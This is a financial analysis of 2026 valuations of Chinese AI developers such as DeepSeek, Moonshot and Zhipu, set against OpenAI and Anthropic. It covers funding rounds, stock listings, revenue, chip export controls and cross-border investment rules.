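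Before June, DeepSeek's employees held options on shares with no market price, which made it hard for the company to match offers from richer rivals. The funding rounds set a price, and the new options that 动察Beating valued at 17.5 billion yuan in June would be worth about 25 billion yuan at the October share price. DeepSeek therefore has a reason to want a high valuation even when it doesn't urgently need cash.

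### The planned Shanghai listing

Options are more useful to employees if they can eventually sell the shares, and Liang reportedly hopes that money from a listing will help him keep key researchers. In July, DeepSeek began preparing to list in mainland China, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026). 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reports that the company plans to finish its accounts by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027, and start trading in 2027.

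DeepSeek chose Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. By 9 September Citic was examining DeepSeek's business and finances, but the two had not signed an agreement for listing guidance, the supervised preparation that a Chinese company must complete before it applies to list. In October the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek was speeding up its preparations and could list early in 2027.

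Citic is advising DeepSeek on its listing, and its investment arm put about 8 billion yuan into the second round. Besides earning fees, the group will gain if the shares trade at a high price.

On 19 November 郑 wrote that people with knowledge of the matter had confirmed Citic's role, which was already known in September. DeepSeek had not announced a listing application, and the size and price of the offering remained unknown. Listing guidance normally takes at least three months, so an application before the end of December is unlikely unless guidance began by early autumn. When DeepSeek applies, its prospectus should contain audited accounts and a history of its share sales, which outsiders can use to check the figures that now come from unnamed investors.

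## StepFun, Baichuan, 01.AI and ByteDance

Chinese media call six developers of large models the "AI tigers" or "six little tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Four of them started in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in Chinese AI, and the two older ones also raised money in that boom. The group does not include DeepSeek, which took no part in that fundraising.

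Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun were still training large general models in 2026. StepFun released its latest, Step 5 Preview, in September, according to 财新网's *T早报｜长鑫科技第五代技术平台量产* (2026). Baichuan now focuses on medical AI, and 01.AI sells AI systems to businesses. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) links their move away from general models to the cost of developing them and to competition, including from DeepSeek.

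| Company | Latest reported valuation | Date | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | up to $12 billion | June 2026 | investors' proposals before a listing |
| Baichuan | about 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | July 2024 | funding round |
| 01.AI | $1 billion | November 2023 | funding round |
| ByteDance | about $400 billion | November 2026 | share buyback |

### StepFun

Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded StepFun in Shanghai. The company builds its models into phones, cars and other devices. According to company figures cited in *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (郭, 2026), the models are in more than 42 million devices and are used almost 20 million times a day. StepFun's own chatbot app is not among China's ten most used.

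StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and almost $2.5 billion in May, as 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reports. The May investors included the image-sensor maker OmniVision, the telecoms company ZTE, and Huaqin and Longcheer, which make phones for other brands. Like DeepSeek's industrial investors, some may have wanted more than a financial return.

The $12 billion valuation comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 8 June that StepFun was about to apply for a Hong Kong listing. According to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026), key investors had proposed valuations of up to that amount, and one source said the figure could change. On 10 June, 郭 put the valuation proposed for cornerstone investors at about $10 billion.

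The May round had an agreed price, but the coverage doesn't give it. China's business register is less useful here than it was for DeepSeek, because it doesn't show how much of StepFun the new investors bought. StepFun's registered capital rose by 135% in April, which would normally mean that new shareholders had received more than half of the company. But StepFun was becoming a joint-stock company that month, and Chinese companies often turn reserves into share capital when they do so.

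StepFun had revenue of almost 500 million yuan in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion yuan in 2026. A $12 billion valuation would be almost 70 times its expected 2026 revenue, but would still have ranked StepFun third among private AI startups in mid-June, well behind Moonshot at $20 billion.

### Baichuan

Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search company Sogou, started Baichuan in 2023 with backing from Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. In July 2024 it raised 5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 20 billion yuan. The other tigers had similar valuations at the time, according to *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的* (白鲸实验室, 2026).

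Wang announced the move into medicine in a letter to staff in April 2025. Almost all the co-founders objected, but Wang had a veto. One of them, Ru Liyun, had wanted Baichuan to concentrate on programming, the market that later transformed Zhipu's sales. By July 2026 Ru had left too, and Wang was the only founding executive remaining. A reorganisation had cut the staff to no more than 300.

白鲸实验室 argues that Baichuan gave up on general models just before they began to pay off. Zhipu's growth supports this, but continuing would have been expensive. Zhipu's adjusted loss in the first half of 2026 was 1.96 billion yuan. At that rate, the 5 billion yuan Baichuan raised in 2024 would have lasted about 15 months, and Baichuan would have had to raise more while many investors doubted that startups could keep up with the large internet companies.

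Baichuan still trains models. It released M4, a medical model, in May 2026. 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026) reports that two versions for specialists, developed with a cancer hospital and a children's hospital in Beijing, were being tried out in clinical settings by July.

No valuation of Baichuan has appeared since July 2024, and that one is a poor guide to its value today. Investors agreed to it when Baichuan was a general-model developer with a different team and plan. Valuations of AI companies have also changed since then. Moonshot's rose more than tenfold in the ten months to October 2026.

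### 01.AI

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in Beijing. The company raised money at a valuation of $1 billion in November 2023 and raised several hundred million dollars more in August 2024. The press reported both rounds, but 01.AI announced neither. Reports of the second round give no valuation, so the last known figure dates from 2023.

In early 2025, 01.AI handed most of its model-training and computing staff to Alibaba, according to Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026). Kai-Fu Lee told Huxiu in a June 2026 interview that the decision depended on the cost of becoming the leader in general models and the chance of success. He now compares 01.AI with Palantir, the US company that builds data systems for governments and large businesses.

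01.AI took orders worth 500 million yuan in 2025, but its audited revenue was half that. A signed contract becomes revenue only as the company does the work, so the 1.5 billion yuan of orders it reported by May 2026 is not a sales figure. Huxiu also questions whether the business can grow without Lee, who personally wins many of its customers.

In the latest investment, on 28 October 2026, state investors from Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to put several hundred million yuan into 01.AI, which will move its headquarters to Linping, 智东西 reported. The announcement gave no valuation, and any that emerges may be a poor guide to what other investors would pay, because the local governments were also paying to attract a company to their area. 01.AI has aimed to go public in 2027, according to 每日经济新闻.

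### ByteDance

ByteDance is the most serious objection to calling DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup. It is private, and it makes the video generator Seedance and China's most popular chatbot, Doubao. The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026) describes it as having become the world's most valuable startup. But that status came from TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. ByteDance still earns most of its money from advertising and shopping on its apps, so investors who buy its shares are mainly buying that business.

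In November 2026 ByteDance offered to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from investors at $241.35 each. The offer values the company at about $400 billion, 20% more than a similar offer did a year earlier. The Information based its report, *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*, partly on a letter to shareholders.

In a buyback, unlike a funding round, the company pays out cash and sets the price itself. Shareholders can refuse to sell, so the price has to be high enough to attract some of them, but it can be lower than the most an outside buyer would pay. ByteDance offered to buy only about 1.5% of the company, so it could find enough sellers even if most shareholders thought the price was too low.

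The price also predated the offer to investors. ByteDance used the same $241.35 when it bought back staff options in October, and the figure had been circulating since early September, according to 凤凰网科技. It is therefore weak evidence of how ByteDance's value changed during the autumn, when AI shares were falling.

This helps to explain the gap between $400 billion and the roughly $600 billion that Caixin reported from sales between investors. At $600 billion, each share would be worth about $362, 50% more than the buyback price. Buyers in those private sales may have been unusually eager, and the sales took place at a different time. ByteDance saves cash by setting a low buyback price, but it also has reasons not to set it too low, since it pays staff partly in options and is competing for AI researchers.

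ByteDance had until 11 December 2026 to go public or let outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes, and it asked to extend the deadline by four years. The buyback may be partly meant to satisfy investors who want their money sooner.

ByteDance's AI business has no separate published valuation. If the whole group is worth $400 billion, the AI business would need to make up about 23% of that to be worth more than DeepSeek was after its second round. This is possible, but the reports don't break down the group's value. ByteDance may soon need to estimate the AI business's value itself, because it plans to give its AI staff 300 million shares that track that value.

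### Why Alibaba's and Baidu's model teams have no valuation

Alibaba develops the Qwen models and Baidu the Ernie models. Both companies are listed, but investors can't buy shares in the model teams alone, so analysts can only estimate how much of each company's value comes from AI.

A startup founded by a former member of one of these teams gives only a rough clue to the team's value. 字母AI (2026) reports in *林俊旸追上李飞飞* that Pragmatik Labs, founded by Lin Junyang, who had led technical work on Qwen, reached a valuation of $5 billion in November 2026. Investors put in only tens of millions of dollars, for less than 2% of the company. The valuation reflects how highly a few investors rate Lin's new venture, while Qwen's models, customers and computing power stayed with Alibaba.

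### Which rules put DeepSeek first

DeepSeek ranks first among companies that are independent, private and mainly AI developers. The table shows the ranking with each of these criteria dropped in turn and the other two kept.

| Rule dropped | Who can join the ranking | Leader in mid-June 2026 | Leader in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nobody new | DeepSeek, $52 billion | DeepSeek, $90 billion |
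| private | Zhipu and MiniMax | Zhipu, $83 billion | DeepSeek, $90 billion |
| mainly an AI developer | ByteDance | ByteDance, at least $330 billion | ByteDance, about $400 billion |
| independent | AI teams inside larger groups | DeepSeek, among those with a valuation | DeepSeek, among those with a valuation |

ByteDance's June figure is the value implied by its previous buyback, and DeepSeek's figures are the best-supported ones from its two rounds.

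The rule that a startup must be private is the hardest to defend. Zhipu did much the same work after its listing in January as before it, yet excluding it determined which company ranked first in June. By December the rule no longer affected first place, because Zhipu's value had fallen to $23 billion while DeepSeek's had risen. It could matter again in 2027, when DeepSeek and Moonshot both hope to list. If DeepSeek listed first, Moonshot would become China's most valuable private AI startup even if its own value did not change.

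Dropping the requirement that a company mainly develop AI changes the ranking most. Many counts of startups have no such requirement. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, defines unicorns as private startups worth at least $1 billion and counts 381 in China. ByteDance fits that definition. But the requirement makes sense for comparing what investors will pay for AI development, since ByteDance's valuation mostly reflects other businesses. The word "mainly" is imprecise, however, and leaves companies such as 01.AI as borderline cases. Baichuan more clearly belongs in the ranking because it still develops its own models. Neither 01.AI nor Baichuan would rank near the top unless its value had risen many times over since it was last reported.

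The effect of dropping the independence rule is uncertain because the teams it would let in have no valuations. ByteDance's AI division would lead in December if it were worth a quarter of the group, but not if it were worth a tenth. DeepSeek was a borderline case because of its close ties to Liang's hedge fund, until the June round brought in outside shareholders.

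## OpenAI and Anthropic, and why they are worth more

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. When DeepSeek's first round closed in June 2026, Anthropic was worth about 19 times as much as DeepSeek and OpenAI about 16 times. By early December, OpenAI was worth about 14 times as much and Anthropic between 18 and 24 times, depending on how many shares one counts. The best explanation is revenue. The gap in revenue is even wider than the gap in value, so investors pay more for each dollar of DeepSeek's revenue.

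### The valuations current in June

OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that investors had committed $122 billion in its latest round, which valued the company at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. SoftBank led the round together with a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, Abu Dhabi's MGX, TPG and accounts that T. Rowe Price advises.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without the conditional part, the round comes to $87 billion and the post-money valuation to $817 billion. Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each, so the three companies account for 90% of the full $122 billion.

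Anthropic announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. It included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon.

Anthropic's single funding round was larger than DeepSeek's best-supported June valuation of $51.8 billion, but only when earlier commitments are counted. The new commitments were $50 billion, slightly less than DeepSeek's value.

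### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public by the end of June, according to the private-market research firm PitchBook (2026). Only Anthropic has listed so far.

OpenAI postponed its listing and sought private funding instead. In September, investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). AI shares then fell sharply. By 6 November, Reuters reported, OpenAI had received $11 billion, the first part of a round at a $1.25 trillion valuation (2026, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had first sought up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, disputed this on television and said the higher valuation had come from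 a media report (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

Friar also confirmed that the $1.25 trillion was a pre-money valuation. The Financial Times had called it post-money, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Friar is the better source, and the difference is under 2% even if the round reaches its reduced target of $20 billion. The round may fall short of that target. Forlini wrote on 4 December that OpenAI was struggling to complete it and planned to go public sometime in 2027, in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

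Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the initial range of $70 to $78, and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) calls it the largest stock-market debut on record. Anthropic eventually sold 1.127 billion shares instead of 980 million, so it raised more than the $81 billion in that headline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports proceeds of $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a separate sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

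### Two market values for one company

Anthropic's shares were trading at about $120 on 4 December, 45% above the offer price. The company's market value is unclear because published figures differ widely. On 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave almost $2.2 trillion at $122.14.

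The small difference in price can't explain a gap of $600 billion. Dividing value by price gives about 13.2 billion shares for the first figure and about 18 billion for the second. The same discrepancy appeared before the listing, when The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) valued the company at $1.02 trillion at the top of the initial price range, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, valued it at $1.4 trillion.

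The larger count probably includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive but do not yet own. Private valuations usually include such shares, so the larger count is the right one for comparing Anthropic with its $965 billion valuation in May. The smaller count is a closer match for DeepSeek's $90 billion valuation, which is based on registered capital and leaves out staff options.

The table divides the value of each US company by the value of three Chinese ones. The US values are $965 billion and $852 billion for June, and $1.6 trillion to $2.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion for December.

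| Chinese company | Value in mid-June | Anthropic / OpenAI, as a multiple of it | Latest value by early December | Anthropic / OpenAI, as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $52 billion | 19 / 16 | $90 billion | 18–24 / 14 |
| Moonshot | $20 billion | 48 / 43 | about $50 billion | 32–43 / 25 |
| Zhipu | $83 billion | 12 / 10 | $23 billion | 69–94 / 54 |

DeepSeek and Moonshot both gained on OpenAI, while Zhipu fell far behind. The gap between American and Chinese AI companies therefore depends heavily on the Chinese company chosen.

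DeepSeek's position against Anthropic is less clear, partly because the two valuations have different dates. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about 17 times as much as DeepSeek, a smaller multiple than in June. The rest of its lead came from a rise in its share price over about a week. EconoTimes reports that the shares rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 by 1 December, around the time they joined several stock indexes. DeepSeek's valuation dates from October, so it could not reflect the same news.

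### Revenue

Anthropic said in May that its run-rate revenue, a figure calculated much like ARR, had passed $47 billion. DeepSeek's was nearing $500 million in July. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was more than 90 times DeepSeek's, but its valuation was only 19 times as high.

Anthropic's prospectus showed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025 and $11.5 billion for a single later quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). That quarter was almost certainly the second of 2026, for which Fortune (2026) had reported expected revenue of $10.9 billion. EconoTimes puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

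OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a month in March and about $10 billion for the third quarter. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts its annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target.

DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by late September. On these figures, Anthropic earns about 68 times as much and OpenAI about 50 times as much. Both revenue ratios are far higher than the corresponding valuation ratios.

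OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not directly comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of similar sales, roughly 20%. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* calls both methods defensible. The choice of method matters for ranking the two American companies but makes little difference to the comparison with China. Even if OpenAI's method halved Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic would still have about 34 times DeepSeek's revenue.

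According to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI's annualised figure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Friar said the business grew 70% in the third quarter, while Landymore and EconoTimes give about 50% for revenue. Friar named no dollar amounts and may have meant something other than revenue.

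Profit doesn't explain the valuation gap. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, or about $147 million a day, while DeepSeek's net loss for all of January to July was about $106 million. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's loss was 24 times Anthropic's, which implies that Anthropic lost about $560 million, though the two companies' accounting differs here too.

Revenue can't explain why DeepSeek is worth as much as it is. Its investors paid about 90 times annualised revenue, while OpenAI's paid 25 times. Faster growth could justify some of the difference, since DeepSeek's revenue had doubled in a few months while OpenAI's had stalled. Growth is a weaker justification when DeepSeek is compared with Anthropic, whose revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026.

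### Computing power and chip controls

A company that can't get enough chips can't serve more customers, however good its model is. Anthropic's May announcement listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. DeepSeek's largest known project, in Ulanqab, will draw about one gigawatt.

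US export controls are one reason for the difference. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the list of permitted chips several times. Huawei can initially supply only about a tenth of the chips that DeepSeek wants for Ulanqab, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, extra investment does not quickly increase sales, which should lower what investors will pay.

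But Anthropic could sign contracts on that scale because it already had tens of billions of dollars in revenue. In its March announcement, OpenAI described a loop in which more computing power leads to better models, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. OpenAI was raising money for data centres at the time, so it had an interest in presenting the loop as reliable. Eight months later, its revenue had stopped growing but its spending was still rising.

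DeepSeek's accounts also show that chips were not the only limit on its sales. It spent 23 times its revenue on AI infrastructure from January to July, and much of that infrastructure must have been used for research, future models and its free chatbot. A company more interested in selling could probably have earned more with the same chips.

The controls may therefore matter more for the future than for the current gap in revenue. If models keep growing, a Chinese developer that has plenty of money but can't get enough chips will fall further behind. Investors who expect Huawei to catch up would pay more for DeepSeek today than investors who don't.

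### The reach of investors

OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money almost anywhere outside China. Anthropic's May round included MGX, the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford, and the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks, about two thirds of what outside investors put into DeepSeek's June round.

This reach makes very large rounds possible. No group of Chinese investors has put anything close to $122 billion into a startup.

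Zhipu is a better test than DeepSeek of how foreign money affects price, because foreigners can buy its shares in Hong Kong. DeepSeek had more than enough Chinese bidders. If access to foreign money were the main reason for the gap, Zhipu should be worth far more relative to its sales than companies closed to foreign investors, and that difference should have lasted. Zhipu did trade at extreme prices in June, but by December it was worth a quarter as much as DeepSeek, which has no known foreign shareholders.

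### Rules on American and Chinese capital

US Treasury rules in force since 2 January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI. They forbid investment in companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that develop a model for any purpose using more than 10^25 calculations in training. If the model's training uses between 10^23 and 10^25 calculations, investors may proceed but must notify the Treasury.

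A common estimate of training computation multiplies a model's active parameters (those it uses for each token) by the number of tokens it reads, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations

V3 alone would have required a notification but would not have triggered the ban. Chinese models have grown since then, and one that took three times as much computing power to train would reach the limit. An American fund considering DeepSeek in 2026 would have had to judge whether DeepSeek's newest and planned models would trigger the ban. Many funds would stay out rather than risk a mistake.

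The rules exempt most investment in listed shares, including those traded in Hong Kong, so Americans can generally buy Zhipu and MiniMax shares there. They also exempt index funds and some small, passive stakes in investment partnerships. European, Gulf and Asian investors are free to invest unless Americans control them, so the law can't fully explain why DeepSeek had no Gulf or European shareholders.

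Restrictions on the Chinese side probably explain more of that. In 2026 the press reported that Beijing had told leading AI startups to refuse American money unless officials approved it. The reports describe guidance to companies, so its limits are less clear than those of the US rules. It applies most easily to private rounds, where a company chooses its shareholders, and less easily to Zhipu, which can't choose who buys its shares on the open market.

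DeepSeek went further than this guidance required and raised money only from Chinese investors. Moonshot decided in May to dismantle its Cayman Islands structure. Both decisions came at a time when foreign shareholders of any kind complicated matters for a Chinese AI company, especially one hoping to list in Shanghai.

These restrictions probably lower Chinese valuations somewhat, but there is little sign that they account for most of the gap. DeepSeek's share price rose 42% between June and October, although the US rules were in force the whole time.

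### Differences between models

Customers seem to react to fairly small differences in quality. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame for OpenAI's flat revenue, according to the Journal report that Forlini cites. One early tester praised the model's ability to operate a computer but would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. If a mixed response to one release can stall OpenAI's sales, a Chinese developer that is a few months behind could lose most of the customers who always want the best model.

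Companies' sales still don't closely match the quality of their models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ranked just behind a Claude model for website building in June, but at its second-quarter rate, Anthropic earned Zhipu's first-half revenue of $142 million in little more than a day.

Large customers must be staying with the American companies for reasons besides quality. These include habit and existing contracts, and many Western businesses are probably unwilling to send their data to a Chinese supplier. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on language model APIs, and that its typical customer generated about nine times as much revenue for the company as a year earlier. Because this growth comes from existing customers, a rival with a slightly better or cheaper model can't easily take it away.

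### Prices charged to users

Chinese developers also earn less because they charge less. Until August, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million for Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the end of 2025. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to produce about 29 times as many output tokens to earn the same revenue.

DeepSeek's price increase supports this explanation, since its annualised revenue more than doubled at around the same time. But DeepSeek can't keep raising its price indefinitely, because other companies can download its models and sell access to them, and customers will leave if DeepSeek charges too much more than those companies.

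Moonshot's experience suggests that price only partly explains why OpenAI and Anthropic are worth more. It charged $15 for K3's output, fairly close to American prices, but its ARR in August was only $1 billion.

DeepSeek's gross margin appears to be close to Anthropic's despite its low prices. It was 44.6% for the whole company from January to July, while PitchBook estimates Anthropic's at approximately 44% in the second quarter. Investors in Anthropic are paying for far more revenue, which does not appear to be more profitable than DeepSeek's.

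### Are the Chinese companies cheap?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are arguably cheap if their models can stay within a few months of the American leaders. At early December's values, all three together would have cost about $163 billion, an eighth of OpenAI's price. They also spend far less. DeepSeek's infrastructure bill for the first seven months of 2026 was about $1.6 billion, while OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites.

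This argument assumes that technical standing will turn into income, and so far very little of it has. DeepSeek's valuation is higher relative to its revenue than that of either American company. An investor who thinks the Chinese companies are cheap has to believe that they will raise prices or win foreign customers, and that they will find enough chips to serve them. DeepSeek's price rise in August is encouraging, but foreign demand and chip supply are bigger concerns.

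### Are the American companies too expensive?

PitchBook calculated that to justify a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Its estimated margin already meets that requirement, but its revenue would have to grow to between five and almost seven times the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Anthropic is now worth considerably more than $965 billion, so buyers at December's price are counting on even stronger results.

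Some of the demand for shares also came from suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI computing power or chips, provided $80 billion of its March round. The seven buyers in Anthropic's private placement were also chipmakers and cloud companies. Like CATL in DeepSeek's rounds, these investors could accept a high price because part of their money may come back to them as sales.

Anthropic's listing is the best answer to this objection. Public investors paid $93.5 billion for shares at a price above the original range, and most of them were not suppliers to the company. The share price's later rise to $120 is weaker evidence. The public bought only 6% to 9% of the company, and if earlier holders are still under a lock-up, as is usual after a US listing, the price reflects trading in a small part of the stock. Zhipu's free float was about 4% when its shares peaked in June, but Anthropic's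 is worth around $135 billion, so moving its price takes far more money.

OpenAI's valuation has less support. The company lowered its price, cut the amount it wanted to raise and still had trouble finding investors, all before the news that its revenue had stopped growing. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it is not short of money. But only some investors were willing to invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November, and others might now ask for a lower one.

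Even a severe correction would probably leave the American companies ahead. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if its gross margin dropped below 35%. A fall of that size from $965 billion would leave Anthropic worth $183 billion to $290 billion, or three and a half to six times DeepSeek's value in June. DeepSeek's value would probably fall too, because investors who had lost faith in Anthropic's margins would have little reason to pay 90 times revenue for a smaller rival.

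## The ranking through 2026, and value set against revenue

MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek each spent part of 2026 as the most valuable of the four main Chinese AI developers. Moonshot, the fourth, led only among the private companies. DeepSeek has been well ahead since its second round in October, but it also has the highest price relative to its sales, and observers disagree about whether its future models can justify that price.

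### The four companies on seven dates

The table gives values in billions of US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. "Agreed" means the price in a funding round or share sale, "sought" means an asking price, and "traded" means a market capitalisation. A date in brackets means the figure is from a different day.

| Date in 2026 | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | no outside price | 4.3, agreed (December) | about 9, traded | about 14, traded |
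| 17 February | no outside price | over 10, agreed or sought | over 11, traded (12 January) | over 15, traded (12 January) |
| 29 May | 44, sought | 20, agreed | 113, traded (high of 28 or 29 May) | 34, traded |
| 16 June | 52, agreed | 20, agreed; 30, sought | 83, traded (15 June) | about 17, traded (15 June) |
| 22 June | 52, agreed | 20, agreed; 30, sought | 137, traded | about 17, traded (15 June) |
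| 20 July | 52, agreed; 70, sought | 20, agreed; 31.5, sought | 53, traded | 12, agreed (10 July) |
| 4 December | 90, agreed (October) | about 50, agreed (October) | 23, traded (estimate) | no current figure |

On 9 January MiniMax was worth about three times as much as Moonshot, the leading private company. But Moonshot's valuation dated from December, before investors had seen how strong demand for AI shares would be in Hong Kong. By mid-February its reported valuation had more than doubled. The two listings may have helped, though Moonshot also released a popular model in January.

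The Hong Kong exchange was closed on 17 February for Chinese New Year. Moonshot still led the private companies, and MiniMax had been ahead of Zhipu in the last comparison, in January.

The ranking of private companies on 29 May depends on whether it counts only agreed valuations or also those under discussion. Moonshot had the highest agreed valuation, at $20 billion, but investors were already discussing $44 billion for DeepSeek.

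DeepSeek's first funding round settled the ranking of private startups on 16 June, but Zhipu, which is publicly traded, was worth 60% more. Zhipu's lead was widest on 22 June, when it closed at 2.6 times DeepSeek's value after reaching 3.3 times during the day. Press figures for Zhipu's value that week vary widely. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) uses $128 billion, which is HK$1 trillion converted to US dollars. Zhipu was worth $137 billion at the close on 22 June and about $124 billion two days later, when its shares closed at HK$2,174.

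### The near-tie on 20 July

On 20 July Zhipu was worth HK$414.6 billion, or about $53 billion, only 2% more than DeepSeek's June valuation.

The tie ended the next day, when Zhipu's shares jumped by almost 30% during trading. It was also based on Zhipu's current share price and a DeepSeek valuation that was five weeks old. DeepSeek was already asking new investors for a valuation of about $70 billion, which would have put it clearly ahead.

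Confusing currencies could also have changed the order. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) appeared three days before the near-tie and gave the value in Singapore dollars. A reader who took the headline figure as US dollars would have put DeepSeek well ahead of Zhipu.

Moonshot's July round eventually valued it at $35 billion, but on 23 July Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, still described the round as close to final. The last valuation at which investors had paid by that date was therefore May's $20 billion.

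### How DeepSeek took the overall lead

DeepSeek moved clearly ahead of Zhipu between 1 September and 9 October because Zhipu's shares fell, reducing its value from $73 billion to $40 billion. DeepSeek's second round had not yet closed, and its last agreed valuation was still the one from June.

DeepSeek's second round made its lead much larger. On 4 December it was worth almost four times as much as Zhipu and 1.8 times as much as Moonshot. The Moonshot figure probably overstates DeepSeek's lead, because DeepSeek's $90 billion includes newly raised money and Moonshot's $50 billion probably does not. Before the new money, DeepSeek was worth about $75 billion, or 1.5 times as much as Moonshot.

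MiniMax's rank in December is uncertain because 证券时报's *港股收评* (2026) and 盖 reported its gains that month as percentages, without a share price. MiniMax would have needed a share price of about HK$505 to match Zhipu on 4 December, almost twice what investors paid in its July placement.

The private companies' values never fall in the table, partly because nobody sets a new price between funding rounds. DeepSeek and Moonshot both got their latest prices in October, before AI shares fell sharply at the end of that month. Zhipu lost 44% between 9 October and 4 December. If DeepSeek had lost the same proportion, it would have been worth about $51 billion, still more than twice as much as Zhipu.

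### The share price at which Zhipu would lead again

Zhipu's November filing, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*, gives a total of 487.6 million shares. To match the $91.7 billion that Yicai Global gives for DeepSeek, Zhipu would need a market value of about HK$717 billion:

HK$717 billion ÷ 487.6 million shares = about HK$1,470 a share

Zhipu's shares closed at about HK$344 on 7 December, on 第一财经's figures, and would have to rise to more than four times that price.

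Zhipu closed at HK$1,457 on 15 June, which valued it at $83 billion. The same price would now value it at about $91 billion, because the company has since increased its share count by 9%.

DeepSeek's reported valuations give similar crossover prices. The best-supported figure, about $90 billion, gives roughly HK$1,440. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣* reports a post-money valuation of 607.8 billion yuan, which gives about HK$1,450.

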